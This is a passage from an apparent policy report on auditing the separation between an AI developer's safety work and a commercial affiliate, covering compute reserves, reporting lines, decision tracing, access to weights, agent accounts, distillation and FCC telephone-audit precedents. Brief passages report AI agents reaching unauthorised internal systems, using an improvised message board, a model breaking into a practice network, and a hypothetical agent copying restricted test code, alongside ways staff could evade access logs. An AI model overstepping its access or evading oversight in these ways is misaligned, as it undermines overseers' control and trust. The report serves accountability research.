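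The leases may also leave xAI with fewer chips for its own work. Udinmwen reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine while SpaceX rents chips to outsiders. Grok Imagine is a product, but a safety team at xAI would have to compete for chips with the same paying customers. A firewall there would need to cover SpaceX's rental business as well as its own AI products.

Hours of computing are harder to compare when a developer uses chips from several suppliers, because some types of chip can do more computation in an hour than others. Anthropic has software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. If the hypothetical developer filled its safety reserve with 1,000 old chips, each a quarter as fast as the other 9,000, safety would have 10% of the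 chips but only 2.7% of the computing power. The reserve should therefore specify the type of chip, or convert the hours to a common unit such as the maximum number of operations the chips could perform in that time.

### What research on compute accounting could add

Researchers have proposed ways to check computing use that rely less on the developer's own logs, such as inferring the type of work from power use and network traffic. Training a large model keeps thousands of accelerators exchanging data in step, whereas answering customers' requests usually involves smaller groups working separately. Monitoring these patterns could reveal a training run on machines the developer had listed as idle. It would be much less useful for checking whether work labelled as safety research is safety research, because a safety experiment and a product training run can look identical from outside.

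Another proposal is to re-run part of a training job. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings, and a checker repeats the training between two copies to see whether the result matches the later one. This could catch a developer that lied about what a job had trained. But the checker needs similar hardware and access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Two honest runs can also differ slightly because of rounding, so the checker has to allow some mismatch, which leaves room for cheating. A match would confirm what the job computed, but not whether it was safety work.

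A third idea is to have chips count their own use and cryptographically sign the totals, so that an administrator could not alter them unnoticed. Manufacturers would have to build the feature securely and developers would have to install the chips, and the totals would still not reveal a job's purpose. None of these methods seems ready for a routine audit of a large, mixed cluster. Job logs, power readings and suppliers' bills are already available and are enough for the June reconciliation.

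## Testing whether staff and decisions are kept separate

A test of staff separation has to establish who employs each person, who directs their work, who pays and promotes them, and who can overrule them. For example, a safety researcher employed by the developer may take her tasks from a manager at the affiliate, receive much of her pay in the affiliate's shares, and answer to an executive of both companies who can reverse her decisions. An auditor who checked only her contract would miss these ties to the affiliate.

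### Employment, direction, pay and authority

The table gives one procedure for each question, written for the invented developer with 300 safety staff.

| Question | Records | Procedure | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who employs them? | Employment contracts, both companies' payrolls for June 2026 | Look up all 300 people in both payrolls by tax number, and compare the payer with the employer in the contract | A person whom the affiliate pays, or whom neither company pays |
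| Who directs the work? | Time sheets, project register and reporting lines, April to June 2026 | For each project to which a safety employee charged time, compare the project's owner, and every manager above the owner, with the affiliate's staff list | A project with an owner or senior manager on the affiliate's list |
| Who pays and promotes them? | Pay, bonus, share and promotion decisions for 2026 | For each decision about a safety employee, compare everyone who rated, proposed or approved it with the affiliate's staff list | A decision in which someone on the affiliate's list took part |
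| Who can overrule them? | Settings and history of the release system, committee minutes, release approvals | For each model released in 2026, list every person who could lift a safety hold, and every person who did, and compare both lists with the affiliate's staff list | A person on the affiliate's list who had this power, whether or not they used it |

Checking who employs each person is the easiest test but reveals the least, because a manager can redirect someone's work in a short conversation, without the paperwork needed to change their employer.

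It is hard to tell from a team's name who directs its work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff within existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded its Preparedness team and that the research leaders in these areas all reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). An auditor could list each member's manager before and after the change and let readers judge whether the team still existed.

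The auditor should run the direction test for the last day of every month, not just for one date in the year, because reporting lines can change within a day. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to stay valid for longer than model audits because companies seldom change their oversight structures, but this reasoning may fit board committees better than reporting lines.

Someone who can dismiss the head of safety can pressure them to lift a safety hold, even if the release system doesn't let that person lift it directly. The auditor could therefore also use the company's bylaws and delegation rules to list everyone who can appoint or dismiss the head of safety or set their pay.

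### Time charged to the affiliate and shares in it

Suppose the auditor finds that 12 of the 300 safety staff (4%) charged time to the affiliate between April and June, and that 45 (15%) hold its shares.

The time charges may breach the invented developer's list of permitted flows, which forbids the affiliate's managers to give tasks to safety staff but lets the affiliate report customers' problems to them. The auditor would have to compare each charge with the task behind it. Two hours spent on a customer's report of a dangerous answer would be allowed, but two weeks spent on the affiliate's billing software at its request would probably be a breach.

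The number of people is also a poor measure of the amount of work. If each of the 300 worked about 500 hours in the quarter, the total was 150,000 hours. The 12 might have charged 1,500 of those hours, or 1%, to the affiliate's work. But if three of the 12 charged 400 hours each, those three spent 80% of their time on it. The finding should give the hours for each person.

Time sheets show only the work for the affiliate that staff chose to record. If 20 safety staff spent a month fixing the affiliate's product but recorded every hour as safety research, an auditor checking time sheets would find none of them. The auditor could catch some of them by comparing the names of safety staff with the names of people who made changes in the affiliate's code repository.

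Nothing in the invented firewall forbids safety staff to own the affiliate's shares, so the 45 shareholders may have broken no rule. Many might have received their shares in an earlier job there. The shares still matter because they give their owners a reason to want a launch to go ahead. If a delay would cut the share price by 5%, a researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000, and one with $3,000 would lose $150. A count of 45 doesn't show this difference, so it would be more useful to report how many of the 45 took part in release decisions and, in broad bands, how much they held.

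The affiliate's records would show the shares it granted to staff. But if the shares trade on a stock exchange, anyone can buy them through a broker, and the company's register may show only the broker's name. The auditor would then depend on signed declarations from staff.

Safety staff who are banned from holding the affiliate's shares would still have a financial incentive to approve a launch if they hold shares in the developer, which earns money from the same launch. The developer could pay people who make release decisions in cash instead of shares, but it might then struggle to recruit them. A milder rule would let them keep their shares but require them to withdraw from decisions that affect the share price.

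### Secondments, transfers and shared executives

In a secondment, one company lends an employee to another for a fixed period. Somebody outside the employer directs the work, so a seconded researcher passes the employment test but fails the direction test. If the rules allow secondments, each one needs a letter that gives the dates and names who will direct the work and who will write the performance review. The auditor can compare the letter with the access logs to find any researcher on loan to the affiliate who still opens unreleased models. That researcher is a channel for information between the two companies, even if nobody intended it.

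Staff who transfer between the companies keep their old loyalties, knowledge and shares. Some organisations therefore bar them from decisions that affect their former employer during a cooling-off period. If that period is 180 days, and a product manager who moved from the affiliate to the safety department on 1 March voted on a model's release on 20 May, the auditor would report an exception because only 80 days had passed.

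Cooling-off periods are a burden in a field with few specialists, and six months is a long time to keep a model tester out of release decisions. Restricting a person's duties after a move is better than restricting the move itself, because California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a new job, and researchers may be unwilling to join a safety department they cannot leave.

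The direction test has a different problem when one person runs both companies. Every safety employee then reports, directly or indirectly, to someone on the affiliate's list, so the auditor would report 300 exceptions. The parties could instead name the shared executives in the rules and state what each may decide. The auditor would then list every safety decision that a shared executive made, changed or approved, and check each one against those limits.

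### Recusal and what minutes can show

Directors who sit on two boards have duties to both companies, but they can recuse themselves from a particular decision by declaring the conflict, leaving the discussion and not voting. Abstaining is weaker, because a director who abstains may stay in the room and try to influence the decision before declining to vote.

To test recusal, the auditor should start from the register of interests, since minutes will not mention a conflict that nobody declared. For each director with a role or shares in the affiliate, the auditor finds every agenda item that concerns the affiliate and inspects the minutes for a declaration, the times at which the director left and returned, and the names of those who voted. The result might read as follows, with the facts invented:

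| Procedure | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| For each of the 11 board items in 2026 that concerned the affiliate, inspect the minutes for a declaration of interest, the times of departure and return, and the names of voters. Report each item for which the minutes lack any of these for a director on the conflict list. | The minutes contained all three for 9 items. We found 2 exceptions. For items 4 and 10, the minutes recorded that director D-3 declared an interest and abstained, but gave no time of departure. |

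A company secretary writes the minutes after a board meeting, usually for the board to approve at its next one. If the board met by video, the auditor can compare the departure times in the minutes with the call's log. The auditor can also check whether a director who left for an item had received the papers for it, which would have let her influence colleagues before the meeting.

Recusal also stops working when too many directors have the same conflict. If five of seven directors sit on both boards, only two remain to decide a dispute between the companies, which may be too few for a valid vote. OpenAI has a similar difficulty because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when these directors' loyalties have conflicted, what they decided, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. An auditor could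 check the last point by inspecting the lawyers' engagement letters.

### Tracing a safety decision

Lists of managers and shareholders show who could have influenced a decision. To find out who did, the auditor has to follow individual decisions from the first report of a risk to the release of the model. The invented developer's file on one model might contain these events:

| Date | Event | Record | Who acted |
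| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 May | A tester reports that the model broke into a practice network | Risk register | Safety researcher |
| 6 May | The severity changes from "high" to "medium" | Edit history of the register | Product manager at the affiliate |
| 8 May | Safety staff ask for two more weeks of tests | Task system | Head of testing |
| 19 May | A sentence recommending a delay disappears from the committee's paper | Version history of the document | Launch manager at the developer |
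| 21 May | The committee approves the release, with no objection in the minutes | Minutes | Five members, including one shared executive |
| 28 May | The model goes on sale | Release log | Release engineer |

The auditor would report that a product manager at the affiliate changed the severity on 6 May, and include any explanation from management. The tester might have requested the edit as a correction. Even so, the firewall's rules should include the reason someone at the affiliate could edit the risk register.

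Delays can also reveal influence. The request for two more weeks of tests went unanswered for 11 days, which left only nine days before the launch. The auditor can report how long each request waited and whose approval it needed, but not whether that person was stalling.

The launch manager who removed the sentence works for the developer, so a comparison with the affiliate's staff list would miss the edit. The parties should define "commercial staff" by job as well as by employer. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives that illustrates why. Citing the New York Times, the letter reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered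 that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This is a third-hand account of a conversation within a single company, but if it is accurate, the commercial pressure came from the developer's own managers.

The auditor should select cases from the risk register as well as the release files, because a report that somebody dropped early may never have reached a release file. If the register contains 80 reports about released models and only 66 appear in the release files, the auditor would list the other 14. Some early signs never become formal reports. Not For Private Gain notes that a team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board as early as May 2026, but did not understand its significance. OpenAI later wiped the board as a side effect of rebuilding the service it ran on. The auditor should also search the security and incident logs, because a trace that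 began with the first formal warning would miss these earlier signs.

A release file with no recorded disagreement is hard to interpret. Staff may have agreed because the model was plainly safe, or kept quiet because they expected to lose the argument or harm their careers. They may also have objected only in informal conversation, or in a meeting whose minutes left the objections out. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day and are often highly critical, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In a company like that, a long run of release files with no objections would suggest that the files omit the debate.

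The developer could make a lack of recorded objections more informative by requiring each reviewer to record a view and their strongest concern before the committee meets. The auditor could then count the missing forms and the concerns that received no written answer. Reviewers might soon learn to write bland answers, but a form with their name and the date on it still makes it harder for them to deny the view they gave than if there were no record.

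### What interviews can add

The IAASB lists "inquire" among the verbs that an agreed-upon procedures (AUP) report may use, so an auditor can ask staff about informal conversations that files don't record and report their answers. But if a researcher says that a manager at the affiliate gave her work, the auditor can confirm only that she said so.

Suppose the auditor asks each of the 12 people who charged time to the affiliate, "Who first asked you to do this work?" The auditor could report that seven named a manager at the affiliate, three named their own manager and two declined to answer, but could not conclude from these answers alone that the affiliate's managers had directed seven safety employees. For stronger evidence, the parties could agree in advance that the auditor will ask for and inspect a message or task number behind each answer. If five of the seven can produce one, the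 auditor can cite those five records as well as the seven answers.

Interview questions have to be narrow. "Since 1 April, has anyone outside the safety department asked you to change a risk rating?" is much clearer than "Have you felt commercial pressure?", which means different things to different people. A fixed list of questions makes it easier for a second auditor to repeat the work, but it prevents the first from pursuing unexpected answers, and a good interviewer learns most from follow-up questions.

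The developer may want control over what the auditor publishes from interviews. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo Research may publish information from talks with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. A similar term in a firewall audit would let the developer block publication of interview answers that no document supports.

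### Protecting staff who speak

Staff who fear for their jobs may not answer honestly. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they have made that fear more plausible.

The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. After a September news story about the design of its Astra model, OpenAI looked for a leak. It suspected three of its researchers of passing information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages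 automatically. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the reporters.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three because they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, not because they raised safety concerns. Its statement, quoted by Financial Express, refers to a "significant breach of trust" that goes beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, but gives no details. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

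The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

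Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed three people for allegedly doing so. This criticism is fair only if the three shared the kind of information OpenAI had promised to share, which is disputed. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and neither side can rely on messages that have disappeared. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and requested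 answers by 13 November.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, and he wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. An auditor can ask for such rules whichever account of the dismissals is true. Under Anthropic's simple version, employees should share information with METR's staff unless it falls into a listed category, such as model designs. Firewall auditors have little need for model designs, so a developer could adopt the same rule with almost no downside.

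The rules should also name an approved channel for answering the auditor that the developer's managers cannot read. Otherwise staff must choose between a company system, where a manager might see their answers, and a private app, which they could get into trouble for using. California protects staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the state's AI act, but that protection may not cover someone who tells an auditor about two weeks of work on billing software. The developer should therefore promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering the auditor's questions.

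The auditor could test that promise six months later without giving the developer any names. Suppose 3 of the 30 people the auditor interviewed have left the company, compared with 14 of the other 270. That is 10% against about 5%, but with numbers this small, three or more of the 17 leavers would be among the 30 by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The auditor could also ask the three why they left, since former employees may have less to fear from answering honestly, unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

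## Testing whether research and models are kept separate

A safety researcher who takes no orders from the affiliate can still leave a model where the affiliate's engineers can access it. Commercial staff can also hold back information, for instance by delaying a study of a product's faults until after the launch. An auditor therefore has to test whether research and models leak to the affiliate and whether commercial staff suppress results.

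### What can cross

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, often before the developer has added protections.

| What can cross | Usual concern | Example of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and checkpoints | Leakage | The affiliate runs a model that safety staff have not finished testing |
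| Training code | Leakage | The affiliate builds a similar model that the developer's safety staff never see |
| Evaluation results | Both | The affiliate trains a model to pass the tests it failed, or a manager hides a bad score |
| Hazardous findings, such as a way around a model's protections | Both | The method spreads to people who could misuse it, or nobody fixes the fault |
| Unpublished papers | Mostly suppression | A manager holds back a paper that would embarrass a product |
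| Customer data | Mostly leakage | The affiliate reads what its competitors' staff typed into the developer's model |

Limiting who may read a hazardous finding makes it less likely to spread but can make it easier to suppress. If only five people may read it, those five can keep it from everyone who should act on it. The rules could require them to send every such finding to the safety committee.

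The rules should also define "access". Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which a person can send requests to a model but sees only its outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights and training data. Grey-box access lies in between. The invented developer lets its affiliate pay for access to released models. Unless the contract specifies black-box access, the affiliate could argue that it had paid for a copy of the weights.

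### Permission and actual access

The auditor first compares the accounts that can open each sensitive repository (a store of code, models or documents) with the list of accounts the developer has approved. Developers often give access to a whole group, such as "launch support", so the auditor must list every member. The auditor then checks the access log to see which accounts opened anything.

For the invented developer's store of unreleased models, the results might be:

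| Procedure | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| List every account that could open the store on 30 June 2026, including through a group. Compare it with the approved list and the affiliate's staff list. | 400 accounts could open the store. The approved list contained 391 accounts, of which 385 could open it. We found 15 exceptions: accounts with permission but no approval. Four of the 15 belonged to people on the affiliate's list. |
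| Query the access log for April to June 2026 for every account that opened or copied a file in the store. Compare these accounts with the results above. | 262 accounts opened or copied a file. Three of them were among the 15 exceptions, and one of the three belonged to a person on the affiliate's list. Two other accounts opened files but could not open the store on 30 June. |

These findings differ because an account can have permission to open files without ever opening them. Twelve of the 15 unapproved accounts never used their permission that quarter. The developer should remove that permission, but the log contains no evidence that anything leaked through those accounts. It is more serious that an employee of the affiliate opened a file. The permission list would also have missed the last two accounts, which might have lost their permission before 30 June or reached the files through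 an administrator's tool.

Even a log entry can be ambiguous, because backup programs open every file and an engineer may open a model's description without touching its weights. The amount of data read helps distinguish these cases. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so an account that read three gigabytes did not copy the whole model.

Once a model has been copied elsewhere, the original store's log doesn't record who uses the copy. The auditor can search the affiliate's storage for files with the same digital fingerprint, but this finds only exact copies, because converting the weights to another format changes the fingerprint.

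An approved list can also become so long that it hardly restricts anyone. If 60 of the affiliate's engineers hold approved exceptions to the firewall's rules, all 60 will pass an auditor's check against the list. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends checking that a company records a reason, an approver and an expiry or renewal date for exceptions to its policies. A firewall auditor could count the exceptions held by the affiliate's staff and report how many have expired.

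### Systems that both companies share

Two companies may be separate on the organisation chart while one team runs the computer systems of both. Suppose the developer and the affiliate share an identity system, and one of the system's administrators works for the affiliate. On the evening of 11 June she adds her own account to a group that can open unreleased models, copies a checkpoint and removes the account. The permission lists for 31 May and 30 June would not show that she had access.

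The auditor should list everyone who can change a group's membership, reset another person's password or log in as another user, and compare those names with the affiliate's staff list. The list should include backup administrators, who may be able to restore a copy of a model without permission to open the original store. A query of the system's change history would find permissions that somebody added and removed within the month.

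Research can also reach the affiliate through shared messaging tools. A safety researcher authorised to download a hazardous finding might post it in a chat channel that includes the affiliate's staff, and the repository's log would show only the permitted download. The auditor could list the channels with members from both companies and the files posted in them, which is quicker and less intrusive than reading the messages. In a shared office, like the one where Cursor's staff worked at xAI, the researcher could also mention the finding in conversation.

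Splitting every shared system would be expensive. Giving the safety repositories their own administrators, employed only by the developer, would probably remove much of the risk for less money. An auditor could check this against the same list of administrators.

### AI agents as account holders

AI agents, like employees, need accounts to open a repository, but a list of approved people may leave the agents out. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that a company's inventory of accounts distinguishes between people, AI agents and service accounts, which programs use. It also tells them to check that automated systems do not create credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, that nobody manages.

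For each agent, the auditor needs to know whose instructions it follows, which credentials it holds and which repositories it opens. Suppose an engineer at the affiliate asks an agent to fix billing software. The agent uses a service account that can open all of the developer's code. While searching for similar code, it opens a safety repository and copies part of a test of hacking ability into the affiliate's software. The engineer has no permission to see that test, and the log identifies only the service account.

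*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, raises the same problem when it asks how a company should decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. It suggests linking agents to specific users, logging each agent's actions under its own identity, and tracking the prompts and data the agent receives.

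NIST has not yet turned these ideas into a guide that an auditor could use as a benchmark. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses, and the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. But NIST points out in a post on those responses that many of the difficulties are decades old, so a developer need not wait for the guide before giving each agent its own account.

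In the meantime, the auditor could take every agent session that opened a safety repository in June and trace it to the person who started it, following the chain back if one agent started another. Suppose there were 9,000 sessions, of which safety staff started 8,676, the affiliate's staff started 14, and 310 had no record of who started them. The 14 are exceptions, and the auditor should treat the 310 as exceptions too, because any of them could have been run for the affiliate.

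Some agents keep notes between tasks. An agent that worked for the safety team on Monday could use Monday's notes in a job for the affiliate on Tuesday, without opening a safety repository again. The firewall's rules could forbid the two companies' agents from sharing stored notes, and the auditor could look for notes that agents had opened both in work for the developer and in work for the affiliate.

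Not For Private Gain reports that in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI reached internal systems they were not authorised to access. An approved access list therefore does not prove which systems agents actually reached.

### Licences and prices

The affiliate may receive some things legitimately, so the auditor has to match each transfer to a licence or service agreement. The agreement should cover that item, predate the transfer and set a price. The auditor should also check invoices against the transfer log to find transfers missing from it.

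The version of a model matters as much as its name. The model whose release the auditor traced earlier went on sale on 28 May. If the affiliate's engineers were using it on 14 May, they had an unreleased version, even if the licence and invoice named the right model.

The auditor can check that the affiliate paid the contract price, but judging whether that price was fair would require an opinion. The auditor can still compare it with the price other customers pay. If the affiliate used 40 billion tokens in June at $2 per million, it paid $80,000, whereas outside customers paying $10 per million would have paid $400,000. The affiliate might have earned a bulk discount, so the auditor should look for outside customers that buy similar volumes. Unreleased research has no outside price, but the parties could agree a formula based on its cost.

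A low price mainly concerns the developer's investors. For safety, what the affiliate received and when it received it usually matter more.

An auditor learns little from this test if the contract allows almost everything. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, for example, covers models and much pre-release research, so an auditor might match every transfer with a licence and still know little about how separate the two companies are.

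### Knowledge that moves without a file

The affiliate can reproduce much of a model's capability without copying its weights. It could use distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and would need only black-box access to the stronger model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

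Anthropic argues that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. An affiliate that distilled the developer's model could therefore sell a product that has some of the model's dangerous abilities but not its safeguards, and that the developer's safety staff have never tested.

Usage records can reveal distillation. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata, and unusually repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. Anthropic is making these claims about competitors, but the method is plausible.

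Detecting distillation from usage patterns would work less well on an affiliate, which is a paying customer and doesn't need fake accounts. Its products may also send nearly identical requests thousands of times a day for innocent reasons. Distillation doesn't always require a large volume, either. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, but only a little over 150,000 to DeepSeek. If an affiliate normally sent a million requests a day, an extra 150,000 spread over a month would raise its traffic by only 0.5%.

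The affiliate's training records would be better evidence. For each model the affiliate trained that year, the auditor could check the list of data sources for outputs from the developer's models, then check whether the licence allowed training on them. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines also direct auditors to contracts on the licensing of model outputs. An affiliate that left the outputs off its list could still pass unless the auditor also examined the training data.

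Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them too. Suppose nine safety staff moved to the affiliate in 2026. The auditor could compare the date each person moved with the date their account lost access to the safety repositories, and might find that seven lost access the same day while the other two kept it for 16 and 41 days. The auditor could then check the log to see whether those two had used their access after moving.

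No record would show a researcher rebuilding a training method from memory, and a cooling-off period cannot make researchers forget what they know. Competitors face the same problem when staff move between them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, according to figures from Zeki, 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

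### Withheld results and publications

Several news reports describe AI companies holding back research for commercial reasons. According to Fortune, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals before publishing. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the withheld work included results in which Google's own models performed worse. It also included research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so protecting Google's image cannot be the whole explanation.

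At OpenAI, the dispute was about economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that this had contributed to at least two departures. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded the research team's scope.

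None of these reports shows that a commercial manager blocked a safety paper. A developer can also have good reasons to hold one back. For example, a study that explains how to make a model write attack software should perhaps never be published in full. An auditor can trace who ordered a delay and what reason they recorded, but cannot decide whether the delay was justified.

Suppose the invented developer's safety staff submitted 60 papers for internal review in 2026, and the rules allowed 60 days for a decision. The developer cleared 41 papers in time and delayed or refused the other 19:

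| Recorded reason | Papers | Decided by safety staff | Decided by commercial staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous information | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Commercial secrets | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Poor quality | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 10 | 9 |

If the rules require a written reason, the three papers without one are exceptions. The two that commercial staff withheld as hazardous also deserve attention, because staff could use that label to withhold a result that is merely embarrassing. The developer could require a safety employee to approve every decision to withhold a paper as hazardous. "Commercial staff" again includes the developer's own product managers, because the reported disputes at DeepMind and OpenAI were about decisions inside the developer.

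A paper can also come out on time but without its most unfavourable result. The auditor could compare the first draft submitted for review with the published version, list every table and chart that was removed, and check the review comments to see who asked for each removal.

For evaluation results, it matters more that they reach the people who decide on a release. If the testing system holds 24 evaluations of a model and the safety committee's papers contain 21, the auditor would list the other three with their scores. The auditor should also count repeated runs, because staff could run a test five times and give the committee only the best score.

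The review register omits awkward results that researchers never wrote up. To look for these, the auditor could ask for a written result, public or internal, from every safety project that used more than 10,000 accelerator-hours. Many experiments fail, so a missing result proves little by itself. Requiring a one-page internal summary at the end of each project would make it easier to tell a failed experiment from one that somebody dropped.

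## What audits of separated affiliates showed in other industries

American regulators tried many of these tests on telephone companies in the early 2000s. Auditors used agreed-upon procedures to check whether each company kept its local network separate from its long-distance business, and the government published the results.

The Bell companies were the regional telephone companies created by the break-up of AT&T. A 1996 law let them sell long-distance calls in their home regions. Rivals such as AT&T needed the Bell companies' local lines to reach customers, so a Bell company could have favoured its own long-distance business by serving it faster or charging it less. Section 272 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 272) therefore required a Bell company to run that business through a separate affiliate. The two had to deal with each other at arm's length, as unrelated companies would,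 and put every transaction in writing for the public to inspect.

### Who designed the telephone audits

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American telecommunications. Its rule *Biennial audit* (2016) required each Bell company to hire and pay an independent auditor every two years. FCC staff developed the audit procedures with state regulators, the Bell companies and other interested parties, and asked for public comment, so the company paying the auditor did not control the procedures. The general audit programme was public from 1997, four years before the first report.

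*Accounting Safeguards Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (FCC, 2002) explains that the FCC chose agreed-upon procedures (AUP) because it wanted the facts, so that the FCC, the states and the public could decide whether a company had complied. The FCC also noted that examination reports typically leave out the tests behind the auditor's opinion.

The Code of Federal Regulations (1997) required the auditor to tell a joint team of federal and state officials, while the audit was under way, about any change in its scope and any meeting with the company to discuss findings. A company could still argue with its auditor over an awkward result, but not without the regulators knowing.

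Ernst & Young's *Report of Independent Accountants on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures*, the first report on the Bell company SBC, names SBC's management and the government team as the parties that agreed the procedures. It was meant solely to help them evaluate management's claim that SBC had complied. At the time, there were limits on who could use agreed-upon procedures reports, but section 272 required the regulators to make the results public.

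### What the auditors tested

The table lists the main requirements, the kinds of evidence that bore on them, and the closest equivalents at an AI developer.

| Requirement | Evidence | Equivalent at an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The affiliate operates independently | Who installs and maintains its equipment, and where it got its assets | Who administers the safety team's computers and model stores |
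| It keeps its own books | Ledgers and written accounting procedures | Internal charges for accelerators |
| It has its own officers, directors and employees | Board minutes and reporting lines | Managers of safety staff, shared directors |
| Its lenders have no claim on the Bell company's assets | Loan and lease agreements | No close equivalent |
| The two companies deal at arm's length | Amounts billed and paid, prices compared with costs | Licences for models, and their prices |
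| The Bell company treats rivals as well as its affiliate | Repair and installation times for each | Waiting times for safety jobs and commercial jobs |

The test in the last row compares how the company treated two groups of customers, so it doesn't require a definition of good service. The test of waiting times for shared AI servers works the same way.

Some findings were inconclusive. In the first audit of Verizon, another Bell company, the auditor could not confirm that Verizon's long-distance affiliates had obtained certain assets independently of the local company. Such a finding shows that the records were inadequate, but not whether the affiliates broke the rule.

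### Verizon's attempt to keep results confidential

Verizon filed its first report in June 2001, covering its New York business during 2000. It asked the FCC to keep information on 40 of the 132 pages confidential. AT&T and CompTel, a trade association of competing telephone companies, asked to see the missing information. AT&T said it could not comment meaningfully on the report without it.

Verizon mainly argued that competitors could use the information to assess its affiliates' finances, growth and market plans. It added that knowing what the affiliates bought and how much they paid might give competitors an advantage in negotiations, and that the affiliates had no similar information about those competitors.

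The FCC rejected Verizon's request in January 2002. It found that Verizon had not explained how publishing particular facts, such as the number of employees, could cause harm. Many of the terms already had to be public, and the rest of the information consisted of totals at least a year old. Above all, the law required publication so that anyone could comment.

A company can make a finding useless by redacting only part of it. In one case, Verizon left visible how well it had served unaffiliated companies but redacted the figures for its own operations, so readers could not tell whether it had favoured itself. An AI developer could do the same by publishing how long safety jobs waited for accelerators but not how long product jobs waited.

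The FCC kept the auditor's working papers confidential, including ledgers, contracts and board minutes. Officials could inspect them, but the public received only a summary of the findings. AI developers could adopt the same arrangement, although even a summary might need redaction if it described a way to make a model dangerous.

SBC and Verizon both asked the FCC to keep their audit results confidential. The FCC refused SBC in September 2002 and Verizon in August 2003, according to its *Section 272(d) Biennial Audit of Verizon Communications, Inc* (2003). It also rejected Verizon's proposal to let people read its report under a protective agreement, because the law gave everyone the right to inspect the results and comment on them. The procedure was routine by the time of SBC's next report, which Ernst & Young submitted on 18 December 2003. The FCC released that report on 26 January 2004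 and allowed 60 days for comments, according to its *Enforcement Bureau Seeks Comment on SBC Communications Inc. Section 272 Biennial Audit* (2004).

### How long it took to act on the findings

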